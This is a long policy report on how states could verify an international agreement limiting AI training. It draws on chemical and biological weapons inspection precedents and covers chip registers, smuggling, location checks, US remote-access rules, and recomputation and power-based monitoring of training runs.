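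Private ownership is easier to deal with. A treaty binds the state, which can then pass laws that bind companies on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do so. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses.

Some AI companies might welcome inspection in principle. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and stronger verification systems, Hürriyet Daily News reported. That doesn't mean Anthropic would show its code to a Chinese inspector. An agreement would also have to settle who is responsible for a data centre that an American company owns in the Gulf and rents to customers in Asia. The simplest rule is to make the host state responsible for access, because it controls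 entry to the building.

### Why biological inspections failed

Governments argued over outside monitoring of biological and chemical weapons long before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted this partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. American and British officials considered biological weapons less useful in war than chemical ones.

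From 1995 a group of member states negotiated a protocol to add verification, and by 2001 the group's chairman had produced a full draft. Under the draft, states would have declared their biological defence programmes and certain laboratories and production sites. Staff from a new international organisation would have visited some of these facilities, chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations. States could also have requested investigations of suspected violations and visits to clear up doubts.

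The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The US government thought the visits would be too weak to catch a careful cheat but intrusive enough to harm honest companies and defence laboratories. Supporters had hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would at least make cheating riskier. The talks worked by consensus, so they could not continue without the United States.

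Biology makes both of Washington's complaints plausible. A laboratory can grow a large amount of a microbe from a tiny sample, so counting the stock reveals little. The same microbe and equipment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to ask what the researchers intended and examine their work in detail, which could expose the strain a company was growing, possibly its most valuable secret.

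The members tried again in December 2022, when they created a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, including verification. They required it to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In 2026, more than fifty years after it took effect, the convention still has no inspectorate or binding system of verification. Trump's AI verification system would face the same difficulty, since software cannot analyse data that laboratories refuse to hand over.

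### How chemical inspectors got in

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced similar worries about military and commercial secrets. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at very short notice with almost no right of refusal, but its officials later worried about what foreign inspectors might see. Britain held practice inspections at its military sites and found that it could protect many secrets without keeping inspectors out. This led to managed access, which allows inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

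The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Members declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit some of them. A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, by naming the site and explaining its suspicion. The accused state must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can negotiate what they see there. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking for particular banned or controlled substances, so that the test does not reveal what else is in a company's products.

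If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. For example, it might refuse to uncover a machine but let inspectors take a sample from the pipe beside it. This prevents the state from using its right to protect secrets as a reason to end the inspection.

The state may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. That has a measurable cost. Suppose a site has 100 halls and 5 contain prohibited work. If the inspectors visit 10, the chance that they enter at least one of those 5 is:

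1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

Visiting 20 halls raises the chance of entering one with a violation to 68 percent. Three separate inspections of 10 halls, with a new random choice each time, would raise it to about 80 percent. These figures assume that an inspector who enters such a hall recognises the violation, which is less likely if half the equipment is covered.

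Managed access has been very successful at winning consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and inspectors have made thousands of visits to industrial sites. Managed access is untested against a determined cheat, however, because by 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. A 1998 US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that samples collected in the United States not be taken abroad for analysis.

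The chemical convention and the draft biological protocol both let states limit what inspectors saw, so managed access alone does not explain why only the chemical convention got its inspectors. The chemical convention had an advantage because inspectors could often learn what they needed from a narrow test. They can check for a nerve agent without learning how a plant makes its pesticides.

A cap on training compute looks more like the chemical case, because inspectors need a total and much of the surrounding detail can stay hidden. A rule against training a model for a forbidden purpose is closer to the biological case, because inspectors would have to examine the data, the model and perhaps the developers' intentions. But states may consider a secret AI violation far more dangerous than they considered a secret biological weapon in the 1970s. They would then want more certainty than either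 convention offers, while also having more to hide.

### Making monitoring acceptable

Reciprocity, which lets each state inspect the other under the same rules, is the simplest answer to the charge that inspection serves one side. But a state can then get no more access than it is prepared to give. If the United States excludes its classified military data centres, China will exclude its own, and neither will know what happens in the other's. Equal inspection rights also give two states unequal coverage when one has more sites than the other. If each is allowed 20 visits, and one has 200 sites while the other has 50, inspectors could visit 10 percent of the first state's sites and 40 percent of the second's.

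Equipment that both sides design and build would address the fear behind the H20 dispute. Harack and colleagues favour separate monitoring devices placed around the AI chips, for instance in the network equipment. These devices can use older, simpler components that both governments can examine or manufacture together. They estimate that states might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's stock. However, external equipment can monitor only what passes through it, so inspectors must also make sure that no cable bypasses it. Each side also learns the system's weak points by helping to design it.

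Automated checks can limit what the verifier learns to a pass or fail result. An agreed program would test B's data in a jointly built neutral data centre. This is the strongest protection for secrets, but it leaves little room for judgement. Someone has to turn the rule into a program in advance, and a new kind of violation may pass because nobody thought to test for it. A "fail" is also poor evidence, since other governments may suspect a software error. If human inspectors then go in to settle the matter, B's secrets are at risk again, though only in disputed cases.

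Trial inspections would let states find out how much real ones would expose. State A could begin by sending its own experts into one of its data centres, with orders to learn as much as they could while posing as inspectors from state B. Britain did much the same in its practice inspections for chemical weapons. A and B could then exchange visits at unimportant sites before opening more sensitive ones. This approach would delay full coverage and give a cheating state time to move its work. A successful trial at a cooperative site would also be weak evidence that the procedure would work at a hostile one, and B would learn from each visit what inspectors tend to miss.

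A government that gains little from the limit may still join for other benefits. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so chemical companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. An AI agreement could offer members chips, access to advanced models or help in building their own. These benefits would have to compete with what countries can already get without inspections. In September 2025 Ma promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, while Kratsios advertised complete packages of American AI technology for export, according to the United Nations transcript.

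Such benefits also make the verifier's job harder. A country that receives 10,000 advanced chips for joining could later use them to break the agreement, so inspectors would have to track them. The offer would do least to persuade the United States and China, which already make or control most of what it includes.

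## Counting and locating chips, at home and abroad

Chip accounting means keeping a register of every AI chip a state holds and checking that register against the hardware. It allows one state to estimate how large a training run another could carry out, even without knowing how the chips are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors first locate the chips, then keep them under observation. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A state can spread a training run over many small sites that are hard to spot, but every site needs chips, and very few companies can make them.

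### From the factory to the scrapyard

When an agreement takes effect, each state would declare the model, serial number, owner and building of every chip it already has. Outsiders can't compile this list themselves. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips, found in April 2026 that it had overcounted by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of its total. That much computing power could carry out 34 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

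Some owners would have a reason to leave chips off the list. A Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia chips would be admitting how it got them. The parties could agree not to ask how a state acquired the chips it declares at the start. That would make the list more complete, but the United States would have to accept chips in China that it had tried to keep out.

New chips are easier to track because the register can begin at the factory. Factories make chips on slices of silicon called wafers, each with room for about 60 large AI chips. If 20 percent of the chips fail testing, 1,000 wafers should yield 48,000 working chips. A factory that falsely reported a 25 percent failure rate could divert 3,000 working chips, about ten times the number needed to reach, within 100 days, the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejected chips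 too.

At the next stage, packaging, a plant mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that supplies it with data. Each AI chip needs several stacks, so the memory makers' sales records provide a separate check on the number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US Commerce Department export rule, already requires factories and packaging plants to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have approved grounds for thinking otherwise. This makes them investigate orders, but it doesn't create a register of finished chips.

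The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, which may then be shipped several times for testing before they reach a data centre, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026). The sender and recipient would both report serial numbers at each handover, so a chip lost on the way would show up as a mismatch. Independent laboratories could also examine shipments. A US rule made this a condition for certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026).

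When the chips arrive, inspectors would match them to the register, seal the racks and install cameras to show whether anyone removes the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if states granted access, because it needs no new technology. After this first inspection, the owner would report every sale, move and repair. Inspectors would also have to collect broken chips or watch B destroy them. If B could write off 5 percent of 100,000 chips each year without showing the remains, it could move 5,000 working chips a year into an unregistered building.

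The agreement must also define which chips to register. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, an informal version of Scher and Thiergart's paper, says most ordinary processors and graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring for now. That could change as algorithms improve. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that some buyers already convert gaming cards for AI work because better chips are hard to get.

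### Why a few factories matter

A register like this would be far more practical for the most advanced AI chips than for ordinary electronics, because the chips depend on a handful of companies while ordinary electronics come from thousands of factories. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them to manufacture most of the world's leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

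Which chips the register counts depends on where in this chain it begins. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it develops with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A register based on Nvidia's sales would miss all of them, but one that began at TSMC's factories could count them, because TSMC makes both companies' chips.

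Rapid growth in sales would also shrink the share of computing power in chips sold before the register began. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the older chips' share of all the computing power ever sold would fall to 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two. However, an agreement that slowed production would also slow this decline, and the older chips would still work.

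A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken the system most. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has them made in China, so inspectors at TSMC would not see them. Chinese factories lack ASML's most advanced machines and have had trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory, but they are improving. Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. With a separate supply chain, the register would work only if China admitted inspectors to its own factories.

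Scher and Thiergart point out that American export controls, by concentrating compute in fewer countries, reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. Huang has an interest in saying so because he wants to sell to China, but developing domestic chips is a plausible response to losing a foreign supplier.

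### How chips escape existing controls

The United States has restricted advanced chip exports to China since 2022, and smuggling in violation of those restrictions is the best available evidence of how chips could evade a tracking system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute and enough for 22 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is well supported, but the upper end depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

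The consultancy SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that this could be 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Either number would exceed Epoch's range, but SemiAnalysis has not disclosed its chip count or explained how it converted that count into gigawatts.

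Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. But court cases cover only the smugglers prosecutors caught. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales could also be a large share of China's compute, which is the share that matters to an agreement.

Customs records suggest that Malaysia is one route for smuggling chips into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries can classify the same goods differently. A shared register would let countries make the same comparison for individual chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced purchases by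 Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and blamed poor coordination between the countries along the way.

Smugglers have also prepared for inspections. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people in connection with the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of them went on to China. According to the indictment, the defendants set up substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them to deceive auditors. A government that wanted to cheat could do the same with far more money and its own customs service.

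### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask B to produce those chips. Suppose B has declared N chips, of which d are missing, and inspectors check n. Each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them do is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors accept a chance b of finding none, the number to check is:

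n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors using the formula would need to check 228 chips, just over 2 percent of the stock, to have a 90 percent chance of discovering at least one missing chip.

| Chips declared | Chips missing | Chips to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 228 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,057 |
| 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 290 | 7,909 |

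The two lower rows use the number of H100s that could reach 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the agreement bans only the larger run, inspectors need to check 80 of every million chips. A ban at 10^24 FLOP requires almost 100 times as many checks, because the state could break it by hiding far fewer chips.

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If a substitute fools them half the time, checking 228 chips gives a 68 percent chance of success, and they would need to check about 455 to get back to 90 percent. Inspectors therefore need a stronger test than reading a label. They can send the chip a challenge, and the chip must compute its response using a secret number that its manufacturer stored inside it.

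B also mustn't be able to learn in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or to rush a chip from one site to another between visits. The inspectors should draw the serial numbers after they arrive and stop all transfers until they finish. Even then, sampling can't reveal a chip that was never registered.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Visits are infrequent, so a verifier might want chips to confirm their location in between. A trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip uses its private key, a secret stored on it, to calculate a reply that no other chip could give, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server.

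Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to calculate its reply. A chip 30 km from the server might take 3 milliseconds to reply, which shows only that it is within 300 km. B can add delay, but it can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about 2,600 km from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, so a reply from Shenzhen through ordinary fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a server in Johor gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. The method is less useful near a border, where a circle with a 300 km radius may cover two countries.

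Other errors could help a cheat. Radio links and specially made hollow fibres carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would take a 1-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 150 km, not 100. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the private key the main security problem. If B extracts the key from a chip, it can move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer in its place. Existing chips weren't designed to resist a government with a well-equipped laboratory, so they would need better protection before a verifier could rely on their replies.

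A chip's failure to respond is also hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off, hidden, or on a military network with no outside connection. The agreement would need a deadline after which an unresponsive chip leads to a visit. When the method works, it can reveal a chip's general area without showing anyone the building, which is an advantage over a visit.

### Location checks in 2026

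American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the location-check bill behind the H20 dispute, in May 2025. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared it in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it hadn't when Eastland wrote.

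The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require signal timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. A company's statement would be much weaker evidence than a signal. Rehman also notes that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, and advance notice would give a smuggler time to arrange the substitutes.

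The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

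Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on software to locate its chips, but Tom's Hardware reported in the second half of 2026 that the company had not released it. The same report shows why ordinary network data can't replace such software. Lava, an Israeli security firm, used monitoring software that can be left open to outsiders to find 32 banned B300 chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, but it couldn't tell where the chips were.

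An American export law would also cover only part of what an agreement needs, because it wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States or to those Huawei makes. China treated the proposal as a threat during the H20 dispute and is unlikely to accept tracking that only Washington controls.

### American chips, a Malaysian building and a Chinese customer

A location check can confirm where a chip is without showing who is using it. Suppose an American company designs 30,000 chips, a Malaysian company installs them in Johor, and a firm in Shenzhen rents them over the internet. The chips are where the register says they are, but the Chinese firm can use them to train a model without importing anything. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's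 AI compute.

Malaysia can legally inspect the building because it stands on Malaysian territory. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help check the register, but they wouldn't identify the customers. The United States can attach conditions to the chips' sale, but it can't send inspectors into the building without Malaysia's consent. China can demand records from the firm in Shenzhen, though it has no right to enter the data centre either.

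The data centre's operator knows who pays the bill, but that payer may be a reseller or a local subsidiary, so finding the real customer can require tracing a chain of owners. Nvidia may know only who bought the servers. Grunewald describes how Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

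Only the firm in Shenzhen necessarily knows what the chips are computing. The operator can see how many chips the firm rents, how long it rents them, and how much electricity they use, but it may not have access to the firm's code or data.

An agreement would have to combine these pieces. Malaysia could declare the chips and admit inspectors, the operator could report its large customers, and China could declare the training run and count it under its own limits. If the operator reported that the firm had rented 30,000 H100s for 100 days, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and China had declared no such run, inspectors would know where to look. But Malaysia would have to join the agreement or at least give its consent. Otherwise, A and B could rent from any country outside the agreement.

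### The American rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the United States tried to close this gap by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres, wherever in the world they are. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the centre will give access to "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

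The rule also applies after a sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

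Malaysia also now needs American licences for advanced chips, whoever the final user is, as do Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports them, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a monthly duty. The department also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

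Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. At 40 percent utilisation, a company renting just under that amount could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10^26. The threshold would therefore catch a frontier training run, but it is too high to enforce a ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

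The count covers linked data centres, which share work and data as a single whole. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and combine them over the internet. The rule may count those sites as linked once they share a job, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

The rule makes suppliers collect information that the US government can't easily get. A supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An agreement could create the same incentive by allowing chip sales only to operators that identify their customers. Neither measure places inspectors in the data centre, and a determined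 customer could still hide behind a convincing front company.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A company challenging the rule could cite both. The rule's reach also depends on foreign data centre operators wanting chips that fall under American export law. If the operator in Johor filled its building with Huawei chips made without American technology, it would not need a licence that the United States could refuse.

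## Checking what declared chips are computing

Suppose A's inspectors have confirmed that B has 30,000 H100s in one building, as listed in its register. B reports that it used them to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the cap, and to serve customers the rest of the time. A has to confirm that B trained the model as described and that the chips ran no other large job. B won't hand over its code, data or model, so A needs evidence it can check without seeing them. Researchers call B the prover, because it has to show that it complies, and A the verifier.

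### Snapshots from inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the design that much of the later work builds on. Each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, would save a copy of part of the chip's memory at random moments. During training, that memory holds some of the numbers that make up the model. The firmware would also store a hash of each copy, a short code that is calculated from the copy and changes if the copy is altered. Inspectors couldn't reconstruct the model from a hash, but they could use it to check whether a file they were shown later was the original.

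B would also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order B used it, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved at intervals). For every snapshot on a chip that inspectors examined, B would have to produce a transcript leading to it. If the snapshot came from a forbidden run, B would have to reveal that run or invent a transcript that ended in the same snapshot.

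Inspectors would need to examine few chips. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within a month of its end. On those assumptions, inspectors in a state with 100,000 H100s would have to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 770 to catch one of 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

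The weakness is that B's own chips supply the evidence. B has them for months between inspections and may be able to change their firmware. If a company in B made the chips, A has even less reason to trust them. Shavit relied on inspectors to find signs of physical tampering, but several later designs collect the evidence with separate equipment.

### One training run from start to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. Nobody has built the system. Harack and colleagues similarly combine monitoring devices with their neutral data centre, which they call mutually verified because both states have checked it. With Shavit's transcripts added, B's training run would go through roughly the following procedure.

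Before training, B sends A hashes of its code, settings and data. During training, it saves a checkpoint about every seven minutes and sends A the hash. The run takes 48 days, so the checkpoints divide it into about 10,000 segments. The hashes commit B to one account of the run without revealing any of it.

Network taps between the servers record a sample of the data the chips send one another, and taps on the building's outside connections record everything that enters or leaves. B keeps the recordings, and A receives only their hashes and timestamps.

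*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the outside tap. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives B a copy of everything the tap sends to A, so B can check that only correct hashes leave. The tap also changes the timing of messages and rewrites some of their technical labels, because B could otherwise use the timing and labels to smuggle out information.

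After the run, A chooses 300 segments at random. B takes the records of those segments into the mutually verified data centre, which has no connection to the internet. Computers there first check the records against A's hashes. They then load the checkpoint from the start of each segment and repeat the training on the same data, which is called recomputation. If W is the checkpoint B declared for the end of the segment and W′ is the recomputed one, the segment passes when:

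‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side measures the overall difference between the two sets of numbers, and ε is the largest difference the parties have agreed to accept. The computers also compare the recorded traffic with the traffic the segment should have produced. Finally, a program adds up the computation used in the whole run and checks the total against the cap.

Only the verdict leaves the site. Even 300 pass-or-fail results total 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, so A can't use them to extract a model.

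Both states still have to trust the computers that produce the verdict. If B supplied them, they might approve everything, and if A supplied them, they might copy B's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the verifier supply and guard the computers while the prover controls everything that leaves the room. Cankaya would have each state bring its own computers, run the same check on both sets and compare the answers. Neither state then has to trust the other's chips, but they need a procedure for cases where the two answers differ.

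### What 300 segments can reveal

If a fraction f of the segments is false and A has n of them recomputed, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the segments are false, checking 300 gives A a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The length of the run hardly matters, because the chance depends on the share of false segments and the number checked. But if only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks give a 26 percent chance, and A would need about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent.

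In this run, 1 percent is 100 segments, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and 0.5 percent of A and B's cap of 10^26. A sample of 300 is therefore more than enough for A and B's cap and probably adequate for a much stricter one, as long as B doesn't spread a violation over many runs.

Recomputing 300 of 10,000 segments takes 3 percent as much computation as the original run. A trusted data centre with 1,000 H100s would need about 43 days, almost as long as the run itself. B could save ten times as many checkpoints, which would shorten the segments and cut the work to four days. But if each checkpoint takes 5 terabytes, B would have to store 500,000 terabytes instead of 50,000. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

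### What the procedure assumes

The 95 percent figure assumes that recomputation detects every false segment. If it misses half of them, the chance of catching B falls to 78 percent. Honest segments can fail too. If one in a thousand fails by accident, checking 300 segments has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Because a failure may be cheating or an error, Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, with B disclosing more at each step.

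Accidental failures are likely because small hardware effects make two repetitions of the same training run drift apart. The parties therefore need to set the tolerance ε above zero. If they set it too low, honest work fails, and if they set it too high, altered work may pass. Checking shorter segments helps because the results have less time to diverge.

Recomputation is most exact on the same model of chip that B used, but A may suspect that B's manufacturer has built a hidden function into it. A could have B convert its code to run on A's chips, but the recomputed results would then differ more from the originals. Imitating B's chips in software would avoid that, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said it would be about 10,000 times more costly.

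B might also forge a history that passes the test. Researchers first developed this kind of recomputation, known as proof of learning, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model, and others soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's problem is harder, because a state knows the true history of its run and might use more computation on the forgery than on the training. No one has proved that any known method makes forgery impractical. But A has an advantage, because B must commit to its account before it knows every test A will use.

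The traffic records must also be complete, which means guarding against hidden radios and disks as well as unrecorded cables. If B encrypts its traffic, it must keep the keys so that the trusted data centre can read the recordings. Cankaya and colleagues designed their taps on the outside connections to stop B from secretly getting the results out, but such taps can't prevent a forbidden computation. To see the computation itself, A would need taps between the servers, and the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips, according to Baker and colleagues.

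Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, could eventually remove the need for a trusted data centre. In 2023, Shavit judged them far too slow for the largest training runs, and Cankaya still treats them as a later replacement for recomputation.

### Looking for work that B didn't declare

Recomputation tests only the work B declared, so B could describe that work truthfully and leave other work out. To catch this, a verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work their owner reports. Over 60 days, B's 30,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days. The declared run uses about 1.45 million, and B says it used the other 350,000 to serve customers. If B used them for a secret training run instead, the run could reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is within A and B's cap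 but 12 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

Power measurements can help separate the two explanations, because training and answering requests draw electricity in different patterns. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software had identified training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Two other 2026 studies, both summarised by Kimpson (2026) in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did test for evasion. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 percent accuracy from a chip's electric current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent using measurements that the chips reported about themselves. Each team taught its software with labelled examples of training and other work. Detection fell to 48 percent in the first study and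 43 percent in the second against some disguises that the software hadn't seen, although an additional test in the first study raised it to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson instead taught the software only what permitted work looks like. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The software learned the patterns of an idle chip and of a chip answering requests, then flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

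These are the most encouraging measurements so far, but they come from one chip running a model far smaller than today's leading ones. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an opponent who had studied it and adapted. False alarms that are tolerable on one chip could overwhelm a verifier watching a whole data centre. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 80,000 a day. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but even a rate 1,000 times lower would mean about 80 a day. A could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised them together, as should happen during a large training run.

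The monitor also depends on honest recordings of permitted work, which A has to make on B's hardware. When Kimpson left one permitted activity out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during that activity, so the mistake was obvious. Secretly including some training in the recordings was more serious, because the monitor then missed hidden training. A verifier can check for this fault by running a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

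Measurement errors also grow with the number of chips. Suppose A can account for B's computation only to within 5 percent. If B has a million H100s, 50,000 of them could run unnoticed and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. The same fraction becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve and states acquire more chips.

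### Limiting what the chips can do together

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical instead of having to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to and from customers, but it would be too slow for the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups requires.

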